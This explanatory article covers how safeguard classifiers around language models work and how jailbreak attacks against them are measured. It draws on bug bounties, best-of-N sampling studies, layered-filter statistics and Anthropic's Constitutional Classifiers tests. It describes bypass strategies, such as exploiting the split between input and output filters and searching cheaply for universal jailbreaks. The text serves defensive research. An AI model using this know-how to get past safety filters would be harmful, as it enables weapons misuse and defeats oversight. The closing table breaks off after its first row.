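# What jailbreaks and classifier bypasses show about AI output filters under attack

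## How filters around a language model work and what counts as breaking them

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of one. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways of asking that get round the training. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore add filters, also called safeguard classifiers, to their most capable models. These are separate AI systems, usually smaller ones, that read the request, the answer or both and can stop the exchange. Much of the work on filters concerns chemical and biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks, where one successful misuse could do great damage.

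The many published results on whether filters withstand a determined attacker often differ because the test methods differ. Some testers attack the model alone, while others attack the whole system. Testers also differ on whether a half-useful answer counts as a successful attack.

### The path of a request

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable public models. If a user asks a question about virology, for example, the classifiers check the question and anything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A user can therefore trip a filter with text they never typed.

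If the input filter flags the request as suspect, the user gets no answer from Fable. Otherwise the model starts to write, and an output filter checks the text as it is written. In Anthropic's original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the output filter produces a new score after every token. The score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a set limit, the text stops. The filter has to check the answer as it is written because users expect to see the text as the model produces it, and nobody can take back a sentence that is already on the screen.

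Protection also depends on how the classifier is deployed. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a deployment error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. At first this looked like a defeat of the filter itself.

An output filter that sees only the answer has a blind spot, because some answers reveal their meaning only beside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that judges the request first and then keeps judging the growing answer in the light of the request. Their first version cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of filters, so they put a very cheap test in front of it. That test is a linear probe, which reuses numbers the guarded model computes anyway while it writes:

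p = σ(w · a + b)

The probe applies weights learned from labelled examples to the model's internal activations at the current token and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusually high score does not block a harmless answer. When the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a second classifier that takes more compute, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). When the system ran silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

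Fable's filters send flagged biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and flagged requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. With this fallback, the user still gets an answer, along with a notice that another model wrote it. Attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning get no fallback.

### Refusals and blocks

A filter's block differs from a refusal, in which the model itself declines because of its training. Programmers can tell the two apart in the data they receive. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases: a filter's block ends the response with a special stop code (confusingly, "refusal"), a request that fails basic validation returns an error, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text.

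A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many reported jailbreaks defeat only the model's training. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier studies tested jailbreaks on a model with no filter around it. They propose a harder test, in which an attack succeeds only if the input filter passes the prompt, the output filter passes the answer, and a judge finds the answer harmful. The two tests can give very different results. One method got harmful answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 99% of its targets, but Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, flagged nearly all of those prompts at the input stage.

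Sharma and colleagues measured the two layers separately. They ran a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) against four set-ups. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training brought that down to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and input and output filters together to 0.5%. The filters therefore accounted for most of the reduction. The starting figure is low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the filters.

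Refusal training can do better than that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for the company's Astra model on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists this as an improvement in the model, separate from its classifiers. An attacker who got past the model's refusals would still face the filters, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how hard those are to bypass.

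### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier outputs a score, and the filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A harmless request or answer that the filter blocks is called a false positive, and a harmful one that gets through is called a miss.

Xin and colleagues ran several filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, all in plain language with no jailbreak. Their published rates work out at roughly these counts:

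| Filter | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 321 | 96 | 21 | 396 |
| Llama Guard | 400 | 17 | 25 | 392 |
| o3 (a general OpenAI model used as a filter) | 413 | 4 | 58 | 359 |
| PromptGuard | 417 | 0 | 417 | 0 |

Xin and colleagues' main finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tried. Some of the best detection rates in their study come from PromptGuard, but it flagged every request, including the harmless ones, so those rates don't show that it can recognize jailbreaks. The results for o3 support the finding better, though o3 flagged about one in seven harmless requests. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversation, because the harmless requests were chosen to be hard cases, such as questions about the history of bombs.

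Developers choose the false-positive rate first. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older and a newer design by setting both to block 0.1% of WildChat and measuring which let fewer attacks through. A claim of robustness means little without a fixed false-positive rate. For example, the prototype in Sharma and colleagues' human red-teaming blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic.

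### What the attacker sees

Attackers differ in how much they can observe. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what an ordinary user sees, which is the returned text or the absence of any. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) contrasts this with white-box access, where the attacker can inspect the model's weights and the gradients that show how a small change in the input would change the output. Outsiders rarely have white-box access to a commercial system. But they can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, so white-box methods still matter to companies that keep their models closed.

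Ordinary users may see more than whether a request was blocked. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, explains that a block can arrive before any output or partway through an answer, and that it comes with the policy area that triggered it, such as "cyber" or "bio", when there is one. This helps honest developers fix their software, but it also gives attackers a little information with each attempt. Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks before any output, including biology requests, to make large-scale probing more expensive. Companies can also look for patterns across many requests from one customer (account-level monitoring), and OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk.

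Invited testers often have a level of access between these two kinds. Sharma and colleagues told their participants how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed the scoring mark. A real attacker without expertise would struggle to learn which answers were good enough, because the only way to check a set of instructions would be to follow them.

Effort aimed at the particular defence matters as much as access. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defence being tested. The method that Llama Guard detected so thoroughly is called "Adaptive", but it adapts to the model it is attacking, and nobody had tuned it against Llama Guard. High detection rates on ready-made attacks are therefore weak evidence of how a filter would perform against someone trying to defeat it specifically. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning about their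 own improved classifiers, which scored well on prompts that red-teamers had written for an earlier version.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry about it more than a jailbreak that works only once because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each step, a figure Sharma and colleagues take from their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting full answers for ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and real attackers try again, so this calculation illustrates the reasoning but does not estimate the risk.

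### How testers score an attack

A test begins with a fixed set of target questions, ten in Sharma and colleagues' study and eight in Cunningham and colleagues'. The tester puts the same questions to a helpful-only model, one trained to be useful but not to refuse. Its answers are the basis for a rubric, a checklist of the facts that a properly informative reply would contain. Another language model scores the answers the attacker obtained against the rubric, and the tester compares that score with the helpful-only model's score.

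The comparison is needed because an attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate, and a wrong answer is of little use to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other.

A long, rambling answer can earn points on a rubric through length alone. Sharma and colleagues think that many of their highest-scoring answers were less useful than the scores suggest. Automatic judges also err in both directions, and Luo and Han found no judging method that clearly agrees best with people.

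The reported success rate also depends on the number of tries and how they are counted. Suppose a tester puts each of 100 harmful requests to a model ten times, and each request succeeds exactly once. The average success rate is 10%, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once is 100%. Papers report both kinds of figure as the "attack success rate". In their control runs, Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Vicuna, an older open model with no filter. The share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once rose from 58% with five tries to 98% with 80. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose only from 5% to 9%.

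The same attack can succeed by one standard and fail by another. Sharma and colleagues collected 113 reports through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. In nine of the reports, the technique got answers to more than six of the ten questions that were at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's answers. When full detail was required, no technique got more than five.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. Sharma and colleagues define it as one that succeeds on the vast majority of questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues, citing them, write "a majority". Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing Sharma and colleagues' work, required detailed answers to all ten questions. A technique that gets answers to seven of ten questions is universal under the second definition but not the third. In a public demonstration described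 in the same post, four participants got answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that only one had a universal jailbreak and called another borderline.

One of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested had five "high-risk" breaks, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail. None got answers to all eight. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

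The right criterion depends on the attacker. The strict one suits a novice who needs guidance at every step. A trained chemist stuck on a single point needs only one good answer, so the loose criterion better reflects that risk.

### Why developers favour filters

A developer can update a filter without changing the model. Anthropic writes the rules for its filters in plain language, as lists of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and has a language model generate training examples from them. When the rules change, the company generates new examples and trains a new classifier. Changing what the model refuses would mean retraining the network that also produces all its other responses.

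Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a change to a model already in public use. The company had launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every biology question, reasoning that it would otherwise have to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Linear probes are less separate from the model they protect, because they read that model's internal activations and need new training for the next one.

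Because filters are easy to replace, test results are also harder to interpret, since each applies to only one version of a filter. In its public demonstration, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week so that participants had a fixed target. A company defending a live service can watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters and retrain the filters against any attacks those users have found.

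## Why a filter's error rate on ordinary traffic does not predict how it fares against an attacker

A filter's miss rate is an average over a particular set of requests. If a developer runs 10,000 harmful requests through a filter and ten get past it, the filter misses 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. Write m(x) for the chance that the filter misses a given input x, and D for the mix of inputs in the test. The measured rate is then

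miss rate = average of m(x) over inputs x drawn from D

A filter's miss rate on ordinary traffic is an average over the inputs that ordinary users type. An attacker looks for an input that the filter will almost certainly miss. Many such inputs can exist even when the average miss rate is tiny, because ordinary users almost never type them.

The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in its *Security Stress Test*. The model blocked every harmful request made directly, yet low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. The test covered the model's own safeguards, not a separate filter, but a filter's average error rate can mislead in the same way.

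### Random faults and deliberate search

Much of safety engineering deals with faults that nobody causes on purpose. *Schneider on Security* lists earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray particles that strike computer chips, which occur at rates nobody controls. Engineers can measure these rates, and can multiply them if the faults are independent, meaning that one fault doesn't make another likelier. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the example of two versions of a program that each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both versions fail together on one demand in a million.

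Failures are rarely independent, even without an attacker. Experiments with separately written programs found that their failures were strongly correlated, partly because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also concludes that independence between versions cannot be assumed. A second version still helps, but by less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

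An attacker makes matters worse by looking for whatever the two versions have in common. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare designing for a hostile opponent to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Unlike a thunderstorm, such an opponent can time an attack for when the backup is out for repair.

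Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability has a place in security, though some researchers in the field conclude that it doesn't because attacks are deliberate. The attacker is uncertain about the system, and its owner is uncertain about when someone will next find a new way in, so both have to reason about chances. But anyone calculating these probabilities has to specify what kind of attacker they are assuming.

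### Many attempts by a blind attacker

The easiest attacker to describe sends one attempt after another and learns nothing. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of getting through. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Attempts | Filter misses 1 in 1,000 | Filter misses 1 in 100 | Filter misses 1 in 10 |
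|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

A filter with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a blind attacker with 3,000 attempts a 95% chance of getting something through. A ban after 20 attempts holds that chance to about 2%, provided the attacker can't open another account. With 50 accounts, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts. A ban also does little for a weak filter, as the last column shows. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests on four models, where capping attempts protected the stronger models much better but made little difference to the weaker ones.

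In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent AI models up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests, with black-box access to most of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The share that succeeded at least once rose to 41% with 100 variations and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and a run of 100 variations cost $9 and got answers to half the requests. These results mostly concern the models' refusals rather than output filters. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because a real attacker would do the same, and they counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information.

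The formula fits these results badly if every request has the same p. A success rate of 41% after 100 attempts corresponds to a p of about 0.5%, and at that rate practically every request would have succeeded within 10,000 attempts. In fact 22% held out. Hughes and colleagues found that a different curve fitted better:

−log(S) = a · N^(−b)

Here S is the share of requests that succeed within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Under this power law, S keeps rising as attempts accumulate, but more and more slowly. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

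Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out where the power law comes from. The simple formula holds for each request separately, but p differs enormously between requests. If half the requests succeed once in 100 attempts and the other half once in 100,000, then after 1,000 attempts nearly all the easy ones have succeeded and almost none of the hard ones, for a total of about 50%. Another 9,000 attempts raise the total only to 55%. With a range of difficulties instead of two, the curve can become a power law. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had no very hard requests in the test, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

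This matters to anyone who tests with a small budget and wants to predict the results of a larger one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict success at 1,000 attempts from 100. When they applied the simple formula to each request's observed success rate, the predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were nearly always too low. A request that fails on all 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, though its true rate may be 1 in 500. Estimating how p varies across all the requests cut the error to 1.7 points. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal, so a ranking of attacks may depend on the tester's budget.

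Biroli (2026) disputes the power law, arguing in *Escaping Alignment* that its exponent gradually increases with the number of attempts. If so, a curve fitted to a short test would understate what an attacker could achieve with many more attempts. Biroli's model predicted results at 10,000 attempts from data on the first 100, but the experiments used small open models and mostly relied on access to their internals.

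More recent models show the same unevenness between requests. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one attack that revises its prompts step by step succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, 247 of them at the first step. If every step had the same small chance of working, the successes would have been spread almost evenly across the steps. Instead, this attacker gained less and less from extra effort.

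### What a searcher gains by learning

For any success rate over N tries, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) requires the tries to differ, either because the attacker varies the input or because the target or its defence behaves randomly. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a request that an input filter has blocked. An output filter may receive different text on each try, because the model's answers vary.

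The same regularity helps the attacker once an input gets through. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program which fails on an input will fail on it again under the same conditions, until someone removes the fault. The first success against a filter might take 1,000 attempts and the second only one. They therefore separate the time to the first new intrusion from the period afterwards, when intruders may exploit the hole intensively until the owner closes it. A hole can also remain in a product's successor. The jailbreak that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a public one developed for the model's predecessor, and it worked without any changes.

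Reusing a successful prompt is less reliable when the attack depends more on chance. When Hughes and colleagues reused text prompts that had already worked, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time, though that is still far better for the attacker than starting over.

Even an attacker with no insight into what works can do better than random guessing by keeping a list of what has failed. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) models someone trying encryption keys one by one. It measures "adversary effort" in attempts, much as reliability is measured by the time until a machine fails. If one key in 1,000 works, someone who never repeats a key is certain to find it within 1,000 attempts, while someone who picks at random each time has a 63% chance. The possible wordings of a request are too numerous to try one by one, so experience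 with what tends to work helps an attacker more than a list of failures.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in the FAR.AI study *AI Security Leaderboard*, give an idea of how much an attacker's skill can raise the success rate. They combined known attack techniques and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations (1.8%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 231 of 500 (46%) that an experienced red-teamer chose from the same techniques. The safeguards were the same in both cases. The red-teamer did not tailor the choices to any one model, so an attacker concentrating on Gemini might have done better.

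### Two layers

Developers often answer that an attacker must get past several safeguards. Timm and colleagues recommend this approach and compare it to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. The comparison works if the safeguards fail for different reasons. For two filters,

chance that both miss = (chance that the first misses) × (chance that the second misses, given that the first did)

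Suppose each of two filters misses 1% of harmful inputs. If the misses are independent, both filters miss 0.01% of those inputs, and a blind attacker needs about 10,000 attempts for a 63% chance of success. If the same inputs defeat both filters, the joint miss rate is 1%, and about 100 attempts give the same chance. In that case, the second filter catches no additional harmful inputs, but it adds cost and possibly more false positives.

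The true figure usually lies between these extremes, and a developer can find it only by testing the second filter on what got past the first. With Anthropic's original classifiers, adding the output filter cut the share of harmful answers from 2% to 0.5%, so it missed roughly a quarter of what had got past the input filter. The test prompts came from earlier red-teaming, and an attacker working against both filters could raise that fraction, for instance by defeating one layer at a time, as some laboratory attacks do.

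Filters that a company trains on the same examples probably share blind spots. Hughes and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They ranked requests by how many attempts each took to succeed, and the rankings for different models mostly agreed, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. These rankings agreed less, at 0.3 to 0.5, with the ranking for a model protected by circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the internal activity leading to harmful output. A second layer needs to fail on different requests from the first, and a different kind of defence seems to do this to some extent.

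Two filters can have a lower joint miss rate than they would if they failed independently. If the second catches every input that the first misses, the joint rate is zero. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, though they don't expect anyone to reach zero in practice.

The value of an extra layer also depends on what the attacker wants. Gashi and colleagues studied a motor controller with three encrypted channels that acts on a majority vote. An attacker must break two channels to send it a false command but only one to read its data. Giving each channel its own key made false commands much harder to send without making the data easier to read. Separate keys could not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption that all three channels shared.

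### Tasks with many steps

A task that requires many successful answers in a row favours the defender. If it has eight steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the attacker completes it about 0.4% of the time. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies this idea in its test of AI agents, counting a jailbreak only when the attacker completes every phase of a task within a fixed budget. It also records how long that takes.

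The 0.4% figure assumes one try per step. An attacker who can repeat each step until it works needs two tries per step on average, or 16 in all. But the attacker has to recognise which answers are correct, and about eight of the 16 tries will be failures that account-level monitoring could detect.

A universal jailbreak removes most of the need for retries. At a 95% success rate per step, the chance of eight successes in a row is 66%. At 75%, the lowest rate that Timm and colleagues accept as universal, it is 10%, so an attacker whose jailbreak passes their test may still have to repeat several steps. These figures assume the steps are independent, but a method that works on one question in a domain will often work on the next. This correlation helps the attacker, as correlation between filters does. In the extreme case, a method with a 50% chance of working succeeds on all eight steps or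 on none, so the attacker's overall chance is 50%, compared with 0.4% if the steps were independent.

### Sparse feedback

A search is also slower when the attacker learns little from each failure. Suppose a successful attack depends on ten yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded will need about 500 tries on average, while one who could see whether each choice had helped could settle them one at a time in about ten. A filter that reports only that it blocked an attempt keeps the attacker closer to the 500-try case, though most real attacks have more than one solution.

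Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Risk Under Pressure*, although neither model they tested had a separate filter. They tuned attacks on a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with full access to its internals, and succeeded on 99% of requests. When they sent the same attacks to a larger model, Qwen3-8B, without tuning on it, only 15% worked, and more tuning on the small model did not raise that rate. The models differ in more than the feedback they gave, so lack of feedback may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that attackers succeed much less often when they must practise on a substitute.

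### What an attack costs

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi and colleagues) mainly argues for rating language models by the computing effort needed to break them, as cryptographers have long rated their systems. In its example, one model complies at once and another resists nine attempts before complying on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes giving less credit to successes that took more steps. A simpler measure, from *TRACE* (2026), divides the average effort per request by the share of requests that succeed. If an attacker spends $2 on each request and a fifth succeed, each success costs $10.

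Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on ten open models and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to succeed on half the requests. One attack uses the model's internals and a lot of computation, while another applies ready-made templates and needs very little. Between the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and one about 15 times its size, the computation needed rose 20-fold for the first attack but less than threefold for the template attack, which still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model. Testing only the first attack would therefore make the larger model look much safer than it is, because a real attacker would use the templates.

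A defence can make one attack harder and another easier. After extra safety training on Qwen3-4B, the success rate of an attack that rewrites its prompts fell from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of an attack that uses the model's internals rose from 36% to 67%. The training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which look nothing like the strings the second attack produces.

Timm and colleagues put the cost in dollars, and count the cost of finding a universal jailbreak instead of a single harmful answer. Their estimate is roughly

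cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts needed to test each candidate

The second factor is adjusted for near-duplicates. Ten variations on one idea count as a single weakness, and an attacker searching at random takes longer to find it than to find one of ten unrelated weaknesses. The third factor depends on how the attacker searches. Showing with confidence that a candidate is universal takes 103 attempts, but a sensible attacker first tries it on eight requests and drops it if it fails on most of them. For chemical weapons questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, dropping weak candidates early cut the estimated cost from about $3,300 to $307.

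These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so a beginner would pay more. They also exclude all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks tuned to a particular defence. An attacker who can use either kind may find a cheaper attack than those these studies priced.

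## Human red teams and bug bounties

Price estimates for automated attacks leave out people who study a particular filter and change tactics as it responds. Bug bounties pay people to do that. Anthropic has run several on the classifiers that guard its Claude models. Participants in one spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but someone found one within a week in a public challenge soon afterwards.

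### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic calls its lists of permitted and forbidden content a constitution. In the chemical-weapons version that Sharma and colleagues describe, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list helps keep the filter from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

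A helpful-only model then writes requests on the subjects in both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic makes more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks, and a third model writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also trains the filter on harmless questions from contractors so that it can recognize ordinary requests.

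Two language models learn from this material, one for inputs and one for outputs. The output filter has the harder job because it must judge an unfinished answer. During training it reads an answer of T tokens and, after each token t, estimates the probability p_t that the complete answer is harmful. Training minimises

loss = λ · L_text + Σ error(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and the error is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a confident estimate is wrong. L_text is the model's ordinary penalty for poor next-token predictions, with weight λ, and it keeps the model from fitting the harm labels too closely. Because every token counts towards the sum, recognising a harmful answer early lowers the total error. As training goes on, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far. This matches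 how a live filter works, since one score above the threshold ends the answer.

All these examples come from Anthropic's rules and its models' knowledge of jailbreaks, so people trying to win a prize may think of attacks that the examples don't include.

### The first bounty

Anthropic ran its first bounty on these filters through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 requests and being blocked by the filters at least three times. Over two months they attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype filters.

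Each participant received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A question counted as answered if the reply scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the technique got answered. For most of the programme, participants could revise a report once after seeing which answers had passed.

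Sharma and colleagues report "over 3,000" hours of total effort, which is the low end of their estimate. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the blocks of time in which each person was active, then calibrated the result against participants' own reports. Because people may exaggerate their hours, even the calibrated figure could be too high.

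Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, and only by combining several techniques. Some questions were much harder than others. With the threshold set at half detail, more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained an answer to the hardest. A developer could therefore make the same filter look stronger or weaker by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

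None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks that don't hide the harmful purpose, though these work on models without filters. The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring system instead. That is encouraging for the filters, but it also means that some of the 3,000 hours went into beating the scoring.

### The public challenge of February 2025

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration that ran for seven days and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The same number of people passed the first level, so the participant count apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

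Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the challenge. Four participants (one a two-person team) passed them all on the sixth and seventh days, and one of the four used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Two days into the challenge, the company had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

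Anthropic had also tested an improved version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, some of them designed to get around classifiers. Only 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers. The demonstration probably used this version or one close to it, since both concerned chemical weapons. If so, people who could keep adjusting their attacks took less than a week to get past classifiers that had stopped more than 95% of the machine-written prompts.

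### Why the two results differ

Chance explains more of the difference than one might expect. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at the rate seen in the public challenge of one per 3,700 hours. The first bounty would then have found none with a probability of

e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 44%

if it involved 3,000 hours of work, or 28% if it involved 4,720. The two results are therefore compatible with equally strong filters. Chance is a poorer explanation if all four people who passed every level count as successes. At that rate, 3,000 hours would produce no success only about 4% of the time.

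However, the filters were probably not equally strong. The prototype in the first bounty blocked so much ordinary traffic that it was useless as a product, but this also made it hard to attack. Anthropic had made the improved version much less restrictive, so a borderline request that the prototype would have stopped was more likely to get through in February.

Participants in the challenge also got faster feedback than those in the first bounty, who had one chance to revise a report. They could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, then adjust and try again. They evidently did this often, at more than 80 chats per hour of effort. A real attacker would have no such grader, and on a live service Anthropic could have changed the classifiers during the week.

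The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that correcting its faults would have changed 0.26% of the verdicts. Most people ran the grader again, so these errors can't account for much of the difference.

### The weaknesses behind the second design

The older design did worse as testing continued. In a later bounty, Cunningham and colleagues put a version of it around Claude Sonnet 3.7 and logged 695,000 requests from red-teamers. They received 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning ones that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. Four of these worked on all eight, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

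The successful attacks exploited the separation between the input and output filters. The input filter could miss a harmful request if no part of it looked harmful on its own. The output filter could also miss harmful content because it had no access to the request.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore let the input classifier follow the whole exchange, which required no special retraining. With this design guarding Claude Opus 4, testers found two high-risk breaks in 226,000 requests. One worked on all eight questions, and its finder reported 100 hours of work.

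Checking every exchange this closely took a lot of compute, so the next version used two stages. A small classifier checked all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger one. The first stage could flag exchanges readily because a flag led only to a closer check. This version had five high-risk breaks in 569,000 requests, almost exactly the same rate as the single classifier.

In the final version, Constitutional Classifiers++, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations. Training such a probe raises a problem that also affects the output filter. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns dangerous. With the loss function described earlier, the best estimate for the shared opening is 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving the error at each token t a weight

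w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_k/τ), summed over all tokens k

where z_t is the probe's smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token that the probe considers harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as safe without a penalty. If it is confidently suspicious of a harmless answer, the penalty is large, as it should be when one flag can cut off a whole reply.

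The probe also makes different mistakes from the other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The scores of two ordinary classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores agreed with those of its paired classifier, even though the probe was trained on the same examples. Averaging the scores of a probe and a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of two classifiers. Filters trained on the same data may therefore miss fewer of the same attacks if they use different information. The saved attacks targeted earlier systems, though, so they can't show how the probe would perform against attacks designed specifically to mislead it.

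Anthropic's summary of this work for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, goes further and describes the internal activations as much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. The bounty tested the probe and the classifier together, so its result doesn't show how much of the system's strength comes from the probe.

### The 1,700-hour test

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No technique got answers to all eight questions, even with half the detail.

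| System | Requests | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
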